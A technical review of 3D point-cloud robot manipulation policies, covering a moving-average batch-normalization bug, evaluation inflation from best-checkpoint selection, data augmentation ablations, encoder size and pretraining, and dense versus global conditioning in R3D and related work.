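The gap in Diffusion Policy's code posed little risk to Diffusion Policy itself, because Chi and colleagues replaced the batch normalization in their image encoder with group normalization. They noted in the paper that this matters when normalization is combined with a moving average of the weights. Their published files reflect the choice. A configuration that Columbia University hosts for IBC, an older method they used for comparison, also turns on group normalization in the image encoder. Hugging Face, which develops the robot-learning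 library LeRobot, publishes a configuration labelled as the original Diffusion Policy setup, with the same setting for a ResNet-18 image encoder trained from scratch.

The people who first used the averaging code had avoided the problem and warned about it in print. But the warning was in their paper's description of the image encoder, while the code was in a separate file that others could reuse without seeing the warning. DP3 also worked, because its own encoder uses layer normalization. The fault appeared only when someone swapped in an encoder from research on 3D recognition, where batch normalization is common. The new encoder was then the most obvious thing to blame.

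The problem would not have been apparent from an ordinary training log. The software raises no error, because 0 and 1 are valid values for a mean and a variance, and the training loss falls as it should. Validation loss, the error on demonstrations held back from training, could have exposed the problem, but only if the code computed it with the averaged copy. If the code used the online network, validation loss would have looked normal even with a success rate of zero. A researcher would then most naturally conclude that the policy imitates recorded data well but fails on the robot, which is a common complaint about imitation learning and the expected result of compounding errors.

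The Columbia University experiment file ranks the saved versions of a network by average test score and keeps the best five, so validation loss didn't decide which networks people kept either. Ranking by test score is reasonable, since low loss doesn't guarantee a working robot, but it also means that a contradiction between good loss and terrible scores would not have stopped anything.

The explanation was also easy to accept, because a few dozen demonstrations are very little data and people expect large networks to do badly on little data. People scrutinize a result less when it matches what they expected.

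### Other code with the same gap

Robot researchers often copy whole projects instead of installing a shared library. For example, the RoboTwin benchmark includes its own copy of DP3, and users who follow its official guide install the policy from that folder. A fix to the original project would not reach such a copy unless somebody added it there.

The loop does no harm in a network without batch normalization, so its presence in a project doesn't make the results wrong. RDT, whose copy has the same gap, is built around a transformer, and transformers normally use layer normalization or RMSNorm. The problem can arise when someone reuses such a project with an encoder that has batch normalization.

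LeRobot's early version of Diffusion Policy had the same parameter-only loop and used the averaged copy whenever the policy was not in training. The developers later removed the averaging because, according to a note in the change, *Remove EMA model from Diffusion Policy* (D-Robotics hosts a copy), it "does not improve the results". The note doesn't mention stored statistics, and a comparison with group normalization switched on would not have revealed a problem with them anyway. Since the change, the online network has controlled the robot. Its statistics are current, so a user who switches to batch normalization no longer encounters the fault.

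People outside robotics have had the same problem. In a PyTorch forum thread, *EMA with batch norm seems to be not working...?*, a user posted moving-average code that loops over only the parameters. It helped the user's other models but broke a ResNet-18, an image network with batch normalization. In a 2021 exchange reposted by Lightrun, a user of a library for learning image features without labels asked whether the averaging function should also cover buffers and proposed a second loop for them. A maintainer answered that the difficulty might be that batch normalization statistics are already a moving average. That is a fair objection to averaging them again, but it doesn't justify leaving them out.

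Other programmers chose to average the buffers too. Wightman (2020), for example, wrote a widely used class that keeps a moving average of everything a network stores. The stored statistics still follow the online network's statistics, but with a lag because the code averages them twice.

A library that leaves buffers out of its moving average doesn't necessarily have the same fault. For example, the documentation for *ExponentialMovingAverage* in MMEngine, a toolkit for training vision models, describes an option to average the buffers too, which is off by default. This default is harmless if the library still copies the buffers, as Hong and colleagues now do. If it neither averages nor copies them, the user has to update the statistics separately. The option's name doesn't indicate which case applies, so one has to read the update function or check the stored statistics.

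### A check that takes a few minutes

You can check whether the copy has received the statistics by printing the three buffers of any batch normalization layer in both networks after some training. If the online network's counter reads 20,000 and the copy's reads 0, the copy has never received them. Its stored means will all be exactly 0 and its variances exactly 1. In a pretrained encoder, the means and variances will equal the values in the downloaded file, so the problem is easier to miss.

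A second test measures the effect on behaviour by computing the loss on one batch of demonstrations three times, with the same random noise and diffusion step: with the online network in training mode, with the online network in evaluation mode, and with the averaged copy in evaluation mode. Training mode changes the stored statistics, so that run is best done on a duplicate of the network. Late in training, the three losses should be close. If only the averaged copy does badly, the averaging code is probably at fault. If the online network gets much worse when it switches to evaluation mode, its stored statistics are poor, and small or unrepresentative batches may well be the cause. This comparison could have distinguished between the two diagnoses in R3D without retraining.

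Researchers can retest old failed policies without retraining them, because the weights are intact. If a saved file contains both the trained network and its averaged copy, they can copy the three buffers from the first to the second. If it contains only the averaged copy, they can rebuild the statistics by passing the original demonstrations through it. Some encoders that the field dismissed may turn out to have learned their tasks.

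## How much does random variation in the training data help?

Random changes to the training data raised the success rate of R3D's own policy from about 76% to 88% on three Easy tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, and from about 46% to 66% on three Hard ones. Hong and colleagues report these results in the revised version of their paper, where they still treat missing data augmentation as a real weakness of earlier 3D policies. The gains are substantial but much too small to explain why policies with stronger encoders had failed almost every time.

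### Overfitting with 50 demonstrations

A network overfits when it learns details peculiar to its training examples instead of what they have in common. The demonstrations for DP3's real tasks averaged between 71 and 114 recorded moments, so 50 of them would give roughly 5,000 pairs of observation and action. These contain less variety than 5,000 unrelated pairs would, because neighbouring moments look almost the same and there are only 50 different starting arrangements of the objects.

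Hong and colleagues trained their policy for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Diffusion training adds fresh noise to the actions in each pass, but without augmentation the point cloud for a given moment is identical every time. A large network can then reduce its loss by recognising individual demonstrations. If a few points on the edge of a shoe appear in only one demonstration, the network can use them to identify it and reproduce its movements, but this doesn't help when the shoe is somewhere new.

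*ManiFlow* reports a similar problem on a real robot. When distracting objects lay around the toy it had to grasp, DP3 tended to overfit to the paths the hand had followed in training. The robot's joint angles offer another shortcut. They indicate roughly how far a movement has progressed, so a policy can often predict the next recorded action from them without using the camera.

When a policy overfits, its success rate typically rises early in training and then falls. Researchers can unintentionally hide the fall by testing many checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) and reporting the best. Ze and colleagues ran 20 trials every 200 epochs and averaged the five highest scores. Over 3,000 epochs, that gives 15 scores. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time at the first five checkpoints and 50% at the other ten. Its reported score would be roughly 80%, although the finished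 network succeeds only half the time.

This method also inflates scores by selecting lucky results. If a policy's true success rate were 50% at all 15 checkpoints, its best five scores would average about 62%, because a score from 20 trials is so noisy. *ManiFlow* used the same method on two of its benchmarks but tested every 50 epochs, so it averaged the best five of 60 scores. The same policy would then get about 70%. (Both estimates assume that luck is independent across checkpoints.) The inflation is much smaller for DP3's MetaWorld tasks, where policies trained for only 1,000 epochs and so had about five scores each.

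Two methods scored this way can be compared, but their absolute success rates are too high and don't show any decline late in training. *ManiFlow* used a stricter method on RoboTwin, with 100 trials of the final checkpoint and three separate training runs. Choosing the best checkpoint is also impractical on a real robot, where testing 15 checkpoints 50 times each would take 750 trials for a single task.

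### Farthest point sampling, step by step

One of R3D's random changes makes use of a detail of farthest point sampling, which thins a large point cloud. For every point x, the algorithm stores the distance to the nearest point it has already chosen:

d(x) = min over chosen points s of ‖x − s‖.

At each step it adds the point with the largest d and updates the distances.

Suppose the algorithm has to keep three of five points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. If it starts from 0, it first adds 10, the farthest point. The points at 1, 2 and 3 are then 1, 2 and 3 away from their nearest chosen point, 0, so it adds 3 and ends with 0, 3 and 10. If it starts from 2, it adds 10, then 0, and ends with 0, 2 and 10. The starting point changes the selection, but both selections cover the line well.

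In PointNet++, Qi and colleagues used this method because it covers a cloud better than random sampling with the same number of points. In the example, three randomly chosen points would miss the isolated one at 10 two times in five. Ze and colleagues chose it for DP3 partly because it makes the sampling less random.

That consistency has a drawback in training. R3D's encoder uses farthest point sampling to choose the centres of small patches of neighbouring points. Common implementations start from the first point in the list, so if the order never changed, the encoder would divide a given cloud into exactly the same patches in every epoch. Hong and colleagues therefore shuffle the points before each training step, so the patch centres vary but the patches still cover the scene.

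### The five random changes

Shuffling is the first of five augmentations. None of them changes the recorded actions, so each makes sense only if the correct movement stays the same, or almost the same, afterward.

Colour jitter changes the colours of the points. Hong and colleagues shift the brightness by up to 0.125 in either direction and multiply contrast and saturation by factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Saturation is how far a colour is from grey. A red point with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 has a grey level of 0.4, if we use the average of the three values. A saturation factor of 0.5 gives a duller red of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, while 1.5 gives a more vivid one of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1. The network can still distinguish a red block from a blue one but can't identify a recording by its exact shades.

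Coordinate noise moves each point independently by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.002, or 2 millimetres along each axis if the coordinates are in metres. This blurs surfaces slightly but barely moves whole objects. The average position of a 100-point object changes by only about 0.2 millimetres.

The noise added to the robot's state is even smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. For a joint angle in radians, that is about a hundredth of a degree, which would move a hand 70 centimetres from the joint by 0.14 millimetres. So little noise seems unlikely to stop a policy from relying on its joint angles. *ManiFlow* uses a much stronger remedy, sometimes hiding the robot's state altogether during training so that the policy has to use its visual input.

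Finally, point dropout removes a random share of the points. Hong and colleagues draw this share uniformly between 0 and 80% for each training example, so a cloud of 1,024 points loses 40% of them on average and can shrink to about 205. Because any point may be missing, the network has to use the overall shape. Dropout only roughly imitates a blocked camera view, because it thins the whole cloud evenly, while an arm in front of the camera removes one region.

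### What the ablation found

Hong and colleagues measured the effect of these changes with an ablation, a set of training runs that differ only in which components they include. They used three tasks in each of RoboTwin's two settings, the clean Easy setting and the cluttered, more varied Hard setting.

All five changes together added about 12 points in the Easy setting and 20 in the Hard one. Both gains are larger than the roughly 7 points that chance in the trials could explain, so they are probably real. The Easy average of 88% matches the finished policy's scores of 91% on the hammer task, 85% on the card and 87% on the shoe.

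In the Easy setting, colour jitter helped more than any other single change, bringing the average to 84.0%. In the Hard setting, point dropout helped most, bringing it to 58.0%. This is somewhat surprising, since colours vary during testing only in the Hard setting. Colour jitter may help in clean scenes because it makes recordings harder to memorise by their exact colours. Dropout may help in cluttered scenes because irrelevant objects take up some of the fixed 1,024 points, leaving fewer on the object that matters.

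These explanations may be unnecessary, because the ranking is uncertain. Colour jitter's gain of 8 points is barely above the margin for chance, and it was the best of several results. If five changes were equally useful, luck would typically put the best almost 3 points above their average. Dropout's gain of 12 points is more convincing.

Adding the other changes to the best single one gained 4 more points in the Easy setting, which could be chance, and 8 in the Hard setting. The combined gain needn't equal the sum of the separate gains, because the changes overlap. For example, removing points at random also changes which patch centres the encoder picks, so it has some of the same effect as shuffling.

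The learning curves, which show the success rate at each checkpoint, support the main result. Without augmentation, success rates fluctuated widely and declined late in training. With augmentation, the curves in the revised version are higher and steadier on all three tasks shown. The largest lasting difference is on the shoe task, where the test shoes are new, so memorising the recorded ones helps little.

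The measured benefit of augmentation also depends on which checkpoints are compared, because performance declines late in training without it. The benefit would look smaller if each policy's best checkpoint were used instead of its final one.

### How far the result can be trusted

Hong and colleagues report no repeated training runs for the ablation, but the paper contains two accidental checks on how much its results vary. One comes from two ablation rows that should be the same, because both use only point dropout. The second row copies this augmentation from FP3, the large 3D policy by Yang and colleagues. The two rows' scores differ by up to 7 points on a task, no more than one would expect from 100 trials each. This is mildly reassuring, unless both rows come from a single trained network tested twice.

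The other check suggests that the ablation may overstate the benefit of augmentation. Without augmentation, the policy scores 67% on the card task in the ablation but 75% in another comparison in the paper. On the Hard version of the hammer task, the corresponding scores are 15% and 24%. Each difference could be chance, but both make the ablation's starting point look low. If the two comparisons used the same policy and the higher scores are closer to the truth, augmentation still clearly helped, adding about 9 points in the Easy setting and 17 in the Hard one.

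A more important limitation is that the ablation uses R3D's own policy, which has a larger encoder than DP3 and a different decoder. DP3 might gain less because its small encoder probably has less capacity to memorise the training data. It also ignores colour, so colour jitter can't affect it.

The ablation doesn't vary the encoder, so it doesn't show that missing augmentation had held back stronger encoders in particular. To show that, Hong and colleagues would have to train a small and a large encoder, each with and without augmentation, and find that the large one gains more from it.

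### What other 3D policies do

Ze and colleagues trained DP3 without augmentation, and their warning about strong augmentation referred to image-based policies. They also had some evidence for leaving colour out. When they added it, DP3's average over six simulated tasks fell from 78.3% to 72.0%, with most of the loss on two tasks. On a real robot, the coloured version did about as well as the original with the yellow cube from the demonstrations, but did poorly with cubes of other colours.

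Colour can also be very valuable. In a task where the robot picks apples out of clutter, adding colour raised *ManiFlow*'s success rate from 57.3% to 86.0% with 100 demonstrations. With only ten demonstrations per task, as in DP3's test, a policy may learn more from misleading colour than from useful colour. Colour jitter is a reasonable compromise because it makes exact shades unreliable but preserves the difference between a red apple and a green bottle.

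*ManiFlow* follows roughly this approach. In most simulated tasks it uses only point coordinates. On real robots it also uses colour and applies jitter to the point cloud with a probability of 0.2. Its appendix describes the jitter as essential for coping with changes in the surroundings and avoiding overfitting to particular lighting, but gives no scores with and without it.

Yang and colleagues trained FP3 on 60,000 demonstrations using point dropout of 0 to 80%, the same range that Hong and colleagues later adopted. They reported no other augmentation and did not test how much dropout contributed. R3D's ablation provides the missing measurement for both practices, though in a different policy and with far less data than FP3 had.

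### Moving the whole scene

*ManiFlow* also reports that SE(3) augmentation, which rotates or shifts the entire point cloud, lowered performance, so the final training recipe omits it. (SE(3) is the set of all rotations and shifts in three dimensions.) The paper gives no figures for the drop, and doesn't say how large the movements were or whether the recorded actions moved with the cloud.

Whether random shifts help could depend on whether the actions move with the point cloud. If the software shifts the cloud 10 centimetres to the left but leaves the recorded joint angles unchanged, the network learns to reach 10 centimetres to the right of the object. Shifting the actions to match is simple if they are hand positions in the same coordinates. If they are joint angles, the software must calculate new ones for every moment of the demonstration, and the arm may be unable to reach some of the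 new positions.

R3D's results don't contradict *ManiFlow* here, because none of the five changes moves the whole scene. Even coordinate noise, which shifts each point separately, leaves the objects where they were. Both papers are consistent with the rule that random changes help when the recorded action remains correct and do harm when it doesn't.

Few independent studies test these methods on point clouds. *ExoGS* (2026) compares several augmentations, but applies them to reconstructed 3D scenes rather than raw point clouds. Colour jitter helped most, followed by changes of viewpoint. Changing the positions of objects helped little because the demonstrations already varied them. The colour result gives R3D some support, but only to a limited extent, because *ExoGS* attributes the benefit to persistent colour differences between synthetic and real scenes, whereas R3D's ablation trains and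 tests in simulation.

*EquiForm* (2026) observes that policies trained on nearly perfect point clouds often do much worse with the sparse, uneven and noisy clouds of real sensors. Coordinate noise and dropout address this problem by adding noise in training, whereas EquiForm cleans the cloud's geometry before the policy uses it. Its network is also designed so that rotating or shifting the scene moves the predicted action accordingly, which avoids the mismatch that can make SE(3) augmentation harmful.

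*From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), a study of robots that grasp and insert connectors, is the closest independent counterpart to R3D's ablation. The settings it varies include small random movements of the whole point cloud, larger shifts and rotations, and changes to the robot's starting pose. It compares pairs of policies that differ in a single training setting, and also records how validation loss relates to success on the real robot.

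## Do larger and pretrained 3D encoders help once the fault is fixed?

Once the fault is fixed, a better kind of encoder helps a 3D policy, and pretraining usually helps too, but a larger encoder can still do worse. At the standard 1,024 points per scene, the smallest version of R3D's own encoder beat two larger versions, so the fault explains only part of why stronger encoders appeared to fail. Hong and colleagues conclude that the best encoder size grows with the number of points, but they tested only two point counts, and other things may have differed between those tests.

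### From points to tokens

R3D first converts the point cloud into a list of vectors, called tokens, for its transformer encoder to process. Farthest point sampling picks N_C centre points spread across the scene. Each centre and its nearest neighbours form a patch, and a very small PointNet with layer normalization turns each patch into one token of D numbers.

Encoders of this type usually express the coordinates of points in a patch relative to its centre. Each patch's token then describes a local shape, such as a curved edge, but not its position in the scene. The encoder therefore adds a positional embedding, a vector computed from the centre's coordinates.

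Self-attention layers then combine information from different patches. For token i, such a layer computes

z_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j,  w_ij = exp(q_i · r_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · r_l / √d),

where q, r and v are three learned projections of each token and d is the length of q. The weights w_ij add up to 1, and w_ij is large when q_i and r_j point in similar directions. A patch on the handle of a mug can thus use information from the body of the mug, or from the hook on which the mug has to hang. PointNet has no such step.

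R3D's encoder outputs the full list of N_C tokens. DP3 compresses the scene into 64 numbers, and Uni3D adds a token to summarise the whole cloud. R3D does neither, so its decoder can use features from particular places in the scene.

### What the encoder owes to Point-SAM and Uni3D

Hong and colleagues present their architecture as a combination of established parts. The encoder comes from *Point-SAM* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a model that separates the objects and parts in a point cloud. R3D's tables spell the name PointSAM. Jiayuan Gu is also the corresponding author of R3D. A user clicks on a point, and the model returns a mask, which is the set of points that belong to the same object or part. Further clicks correct the mask.

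Point-SAM in turn borrowed from Uni3D, which had the same sequence of centres, neighbours, small PointNet and transformer. Uni3D's transformer has the same structure as those for images, so it can start from weights trained on photographs, as R3D's encoder does. The benefit seems small. In a test with 1,156 object categories, *Uni3D* reports 45.8% accuracy for a mid-sized model started from the best image weights and 44.8% for one started from random weights. When the image weights stayed frozen during training, accuracy fell to 15.7%.

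R3D forms patches differently from Point-SAM. In the earlier example, five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, with centres at 0, 3 and 10. If each patch holds a centre and its nearest neighbour, the patches are {0, 1}, {3, 2} and {10, 3}. The point at 3 appears twice, and the last patch joins two points that are far apart. Point-SAM instead assigns every point to its nearest centre, as in a Voronoi diagram, which gives {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {10}.

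The Voronoi method saves computation because it puts no point in more than one patch. With Point-SAM's default of 512 patches of 64 points, nearest-neighbour grouping processes 32,768 entries for a cloud of 10,000 points. On outdoor scans, Zhou and colleagues found that the Voronoi version processed 13.7 clouds per second, compared with 5.2 for nearest-neighbour grouping. Its masks were often better after one click and slightly worse after ten.

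Hong and colleagues went back to nearest neighbours because this worked better on their data. The extra computation matters less when a cloud has only 1,024 points.

### At 1,024 points, the smallest encoder wins

Hong and colleagues compared three transformer sizes, called tiny, small and base, whose weights take up 53, 115 and 366 megabytes. Their released weights have 13.9 million parameters, which matches the tiny version at four bytes per parameter. At that rate, the base version has about 96 million parameters. Even the base version is less than a tenth the size of the largest Uni3D and about a third the size of the 300-million-parameter encoder in FP3, the large policy by Yang and colleagues.

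These are the average success rates on five Easy tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, in per cent:

| Points | Demonstrations per task | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 50 | 83.8 | 76.8 | 73.0 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 95.3 | 89.0 | 86.5 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 88.2 |
| 8,192 | 50 | 68.0 | 81.8 | 80.2 |

With 100 trials per task, chance could explain a gap of about 5 points at these success rates. With 50 demonstrations, the tiny encoder leads both of the others by more than that, but the small and base encoders differ by no more than that. The ranking varies by task. According to Hong and colleagues' project page, the small encoder is best at moving the card, with 92% success against 85% for tiny, but it trails tiny by 19 points on the shoe task and 15 on the hammer task. The base encoder also beats the small one on the shoe and hammer tasks.

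This should be read alongside the corrected comparison, in which PointSAM's encoder beat PointNet by about 10 points inside DP3. The gap is larger in R3D's own policy. With the standard four-block decoder, a light PointNet encoder averaged 47.7% on the card, shoe and switch tasks, and the transformer averaged 76.0%. Some of that 28-point gap probably comes from pretraining, since the transformer's scores match those of the finished policy, which uses a pretrained encoder.

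Ze and colleagues' finding that simple encoders beat sophisticated ones therefore doesn't hold in these tests. But within a single family of encoders, at the density most of these policies use, larger encoders still do worse, though the loss is now about 11 points instead of a drop to zero.

Overfitting alone doesn't seem to explain why the larger encoders do worse. A network with seven times as many parameters can memorise 50 demonstrations more easily, but it should then catch up as the demonstrations increase. The base encoder trails the tiny one by 10.8 points with 50 demonstrations and still trails by 9.6 with 200. It fails 1.7 times as often as the tiny encoder with 50 demonstrations and more than five times as often with 200. Two hundred demonstrations are still very few, so the larger encoders might catch up with thousands, but these results show no sign that they had begun to.

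An unlucky training run is also an unlikely cause, because the three sizes rank in the same order at all three demonstration counts. A problem with the pretraining is harder to rule out. If it suited the tiny encoder better than the base one, every policy that started from the base encoder would be at a disadvantage. Larger transformers also often need different learning rates, so a training recipe tuned on the tiny version could make the others perform worse.

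### At 8,192 points, the order changes

With point clouds eight times as dense, the small and base encoders beat the tiny one by 13.8 and 12.2 points. The 1.6-point gap between small and base could easily be chance. The evidence therefore supports using an encoder larger than tiny at this density, but not choosing small over base.

Hong and colleagues attribute the change to capacity, because a denser cloud contains more detail and a larger network can represent more of it. Uni3D's object recognition results fit this explanation. With up to 10,000 points per object, accuracy on the 1,156 categories rose steadily from 46.5% with 6 million parameters to 55.3% with a billion. But Uni3D also trained on nearly a million shapes, so its larger models had far more data to learn from as well as denser clouds.

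Limited capacity is a less convincing explanation for the tiny encoder's drop from 83.8% to 68.0% when it received more points. A small network might not benefit from extra detail, but it is less clear why the detail would hurt it so much when it had done well with fewer points from the same kind of scene.

Patch settings may be part of the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested a single trained Point-SAM on indoor scans that averaged about 500,000 points. After ten clicks, its masks overlapped the true ones by 76.7% with 512 patches of 64 points, and by 90.5% with 2,048 patches of 256 points. (Overlap here is intersection over union, the number of points in both masks divided by the number in either.) The network was the same both times, so a change in point density can require different patches without requiring a larger encoder. Poorly chosen patches would affect all three of R3D's encoders,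 but they might affect the larger ones less.

Pretraining changed along with point density, because Hong and colleagues pretrained each encoder with the number of points it would later receive. The 8,192-point encoders therefore started from different weights.

The base encoder improved from 73.0% to 80.2% with the number of demonstrations fixed at 50. Denser input may itself reduce overfitting by making the demonstrations harder to memorise. Point dropout more often leaves a recognisable scene when it starts with 8,192 points, and there are many more ways to choose the patch centres. This is speculative, but it would explain why a large encoder can do better without more demonstrations.

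The best score with 1,024 points was 83.8%, from the tiny encoder, and the best with 8,192 points was 81.8%, from the small encoder. For anyone building a policy, these scores matter more than how the encoders rank. In these simulated tasks, the extra points and larger network brought no measurable benefit over the tiny encoder with 1,024 points. Simulated point clouds are clean and already cropped to the relevant objects, so extra points might help more in a real scene with thin handles and noisy depth.

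The 8,192-point results come from five simulated RoboTwin tasks, although the project page labels them the "real-world dense setting". In the first version of the paper, Hong and colleagues recommend the small encoder for real robots at this density, but say they used the tiny one in their own real-world comparison. The rule that encoder size should grow with density is therefore based on two densities in simulation. A test at 2,048 and 4,096 points, with the patches tuned at each density, would show whether the best encoder size rises steadily.

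### Pretraining on segmentation

Before training the policy, Hong and colleagues train its encoder to segment point clouds, following Point-SAM's procedure. A program simulates a user by clicking inside an object or part whose true mask is known. The model predicts a mask, and the program places the next click in a region the model got wrong. Point-SAM's procedure repeats this for seven rounds per mask.

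The loss has two parts. Focal loss checks each point separately and gives more weight to points that the model finds difficult. Dice loss compares whole masks:

1 − 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A is the predicted mask and B the true one. If a handle has 100 points and the model selects 80, of which 60 are correct, the loss is 1 − 120/180, or about 0.33. To lower it, the encoder has to learn features that indicate where the handle ends and the pot begins. A robot needs much the same information to grasp the handle.

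The training data come from ScanNet and ARKitScenes, two collections of scanned indoor scenes, and PartNeXt, a synthetic set of objects that adds finer detail, with parts labelled at several levels. Hong and colleagues cut the scenes into blocks because 1,024 points are too few for a whole room. Spread over 60 square metres of floor, walls and furniture, the points would be about 24 centimetres apart and could miss a mug altogether. Pretraining ran for 40 epochs on eight NVIDIA H20 processors.

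More varied training data improved Point-SAM itself. When Zhou and colleagues trained it only on PartNet, a set of objects with labelled parts, its masks on unfamiliar kinds of object overlapped the true ones by 38.2% after one click. Adding 20,000 shapes with automatically generated labels raised this to 44.5%, and their full mixture of scenes and objects raised it to 47.9%.

The first version of R3D reports that pretraining the encoder raised the robot policy's average success rate on four Easy tasks from 65.75% to 77.5%. Most of the gain came from the shoe task, where success rose from 60% to 92%. The test shoes are new to the policy, so one would expect general knowledge of shapes to help most on this task. Success rose by 12 points on the card task and 4 on the hammer task, and fell by 1 point on the switch task. The average gain on these three tasks was 5 points, which could be due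 to chance.

### Segmentation, alignment or generation?

Hong and colleagues chose segmentation for pretraining because a policy has to understand scenes, objects and parts. They compared it with two other kinds of pretraining.

The first is Uni3D's alignment with images and text. For a batch of N objects, let p_i be the features of a point cloud and t_i those of its description, both scaled to length 1. One of the four terms in Uni3D's loss is the average over the batch of

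−log [ exp(p_i · t_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(p_i · t_j / τ) ],

where τ is a learned constant. The term is small when the cloud of a chair matches its own description better than those of the other objects. A second term starts from the description and looks for the cloud, and the remaining two do the same with images.

The second alternative is 3D generation, for which Hong and colleagues used the encoder of TripoSG, a model that creates 3D shapes. They compared each pretrained encoder with the same encoder trained from scratch, on four RoboTwin tasks that included moving a card in the Easy setting and using the hammer and lifting a pot in the Hard one. They used no data augmentation. Averaging their results over the four tasks gives these success rates, in per cent:

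| Pretraining task | Encoder | From scratch | Pretrained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | PointSAM | 46.5 | 59.5 | +13.0 |
| Image-text alignment | Uni3D | 42.8 | 62.8 | +20.0 |
| 3D generation | TripoSG | 28.0 | 20.3 | −7.8 |

Alignment gained more than segmentation on all four tasks and had the higher final average, so the comparison doesn't support segmentation as the best choice. It doesn't establish that alignment is better either, because the final averages differ by only 3.3 points, and the gains differ by 7 points, which is within the margin of about 9 that applies when four averages are involved. Hong and colleagues' summary, that segmentation and alignment transfer most reliably, is fair.

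The gains over training from scratch are more reliable, since both exceed the margin of about 6 points, but they are uneven. More than half of each total gain came from one task, where success rose by 33 points with segmentation and by 42 with alignment. On the Hard hammer task, the gains were only 5 and 7 points, and neither pretrained encoder succeeded in more than a quarter of the trials.

Alignment's success is somewhat surprising, because its loss compares whole objects with whole descriptions, while R3D's decoder depends on features for individual patches. But Uni3D seems to learn a lot about parts anyway. Zhou and colleagues gave several pretrained encoders one labelled example per category and trained a small classifier to label the parts of other objects. With the same kind of classifier, Uni3D scored 71.5% and Point-SAM 73.9%, so the two forms of pretraining may give a robot policy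 rather similar features.

The amount of data could also explain alignment's results. Uni3D learned from nearly a million shapes, 10 million images and 70 million texts, which are far more varied than a collection of indoor scans. Separating the effect of the task from that of the data would require training the same encoder on the same shapes, once with each loss.

The poor result for generation comes mostly from the card task, where success fell from 50% to 8%. On the pot task, pretraining raised success from 46% to 59%. Even when trained from scratch, TripoSG's encoder reached only 4% on a task where the other two reached about 50%, so its design seems badly suited to this policy. Results from this one encoder aren't enough to rule out generation as a form of pretraining.

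Because the comparison left out augmentation, it may overstate how much pretraining helps the finished policy. Augmentation and pretraining both make a network less dependent on accidental details of 50 demonstrations, so their benefits probably overlap.

### Other evidence on pretrained 3D encoders

Pretraining also helped in earlier work on robots. *SUGAR* (2024) trained a point cloud transformer on five tasks at once, including segmentation, alignment with other kinds of data, and predicting how to grasp an object. On three robot-related tasks, this transformer outperformed models trained from scratch. Segmentation and alignment can evidently be trained together, and since they performed about equally well in R3D, combining them would be a natural next test.

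*Point Cloud Matters* (2024) compared kinds of visual input for robot learning and found that point clouds had the highest average success rate both with and without pretraining. The advantage of 3D input therefore doesn't depend on a pretrained encoder, although pretraining may add to it.

FP3 is the main evidence for much larger encoders. It used 60,000 robot demonstrations, 300 times the largest number in R3D's comparison of encoder sizes, so its success need not contradict R3D. A large encoder may well help with that much data, though Yang and colleagues didn't show that a smaller one would have done worse.

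Newer segmentation models offer other encoders to try. *P3-SAM* (2025), which finds the parts of an object from a single click, calls Sonata an especially strong encoder. Sonata is a version of Point Transformer pretrained on unlabeled point clouds, which R3D's comparison did not test. It is also based on one of the encoders that scored almost nothing in DP3. *PartSAM* (2025) trains a similar click-based model on a larger, specially collected set of part labels.

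Neither model's features have been shown to help a robot, and adapting them for one would take some work. Both models can use surface normals, the directions in which a surface faces, and P3-SAM takes these from a complete mesh of the object. A robot would have to estimate them from noisy depth images that show only one or two sides of the object.

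## How should the policy turn 3D features into movements?

Letting R3D's decoder use features from every part of the scene, instead of one summary of the whole, raised the policy's average success rate from 69.6% to 81.8% on five Easy tasks in RoboTwin 2.0. Training the decoder to predict the gripper's pose as well as the joint angles helped little, if at all. Making the decoder deeper than four blocks also helped little, and a shallow decoder is much faster.

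### One summary for all the movements

DP3's encoder compresses the scene into 64 numbers before the decoder starts work. Together with the robot's pose and the diffusion step, these form a single vector c. The decoder applies c through FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation. For each feature h of the planned actions, a layer computes

h′ = s(c) · h + b(c),

where s and b are learned functions of c. Suppose a feature is 0.5 at the start of the planned sequence and 1.0 at the end. If the scene gives s = 2 and b = −1, the two values become 0 and 1. Another scene gives another s and b, so the same noisy actions turn into different movements.

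Every moment of the sequence gets the same s and b. If the task is to put a kettle on a stove, c has to hold the position of the handle, the angle of the kettle and the kettle's destination, even though the robot needs them at different times. Training can teach the encoder to keep what a task requires, and 64 numbers may be plenty for some tasks, but the decoder can't recover anything the encoder discards.

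### Different features for each movement

R3D's decoder is a Diffusion Transformer, a design that comes from image generation. It represents each future moment as an action token, and in simulation it plans 16 moments at a time. In every block, the action tokens first exchange information with one another. Cross-attention then brings in the scene. It uses the same weighted sum as self-attention in the encoder,

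z_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j,  but q_i now comes from action token i, while r_j and v_j come from patch j. The layer again gets the weights w_ij by exponentiating the scores q_i · r_j / √d and scaling the results to add up to 1. The list of patches covers the current and previous observations, and it also includes tokens for the robot's joint positions.

In a scene with three patches, the kettle's handle might be 30 centimetres from the robot, its body 40 and the stove 80. If v holds only these distances, and the scores q · r / √d for the moment of grasping are 6, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. The weighted average is then 30.2 centimetres, close to the handle's distance. For a later moment, when the robot sets the kettle down, the scores might be 0, 1 and 6, which gives 79.6 centimetres, so each action token gets the position it needs from the same scene.

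This works only if the scores differ clearly. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, the first average would be 33.2 centimetres, and the gripper could miss the handle. Real features are more complicated than distances, and later layers can correct such errors, but the example shows why training has to make the attention selective.

Cross-attention also needs several scene tokens. If there were only one, its weight would always be 1, and every action token would receive the same vector. The benefit therefore depends on an encoder that keeps its patches separate. Hong and colleagues call the combination of cross-attention and separate patches "dense conditioning", and the use of a single summary "global conditioning".

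### How much dense conditioning helped

Both policies in the comparison start from the same kind of pretrained encoder. Their success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Conditioning | Place shoe | Move card | Beat hammer | Turn switch | Open microwave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 60 | 76 | 86 | 28 | 98 | 69.6 |
| Dense | 92 | 70 | 94 | 54 | 99 | 81.8 |

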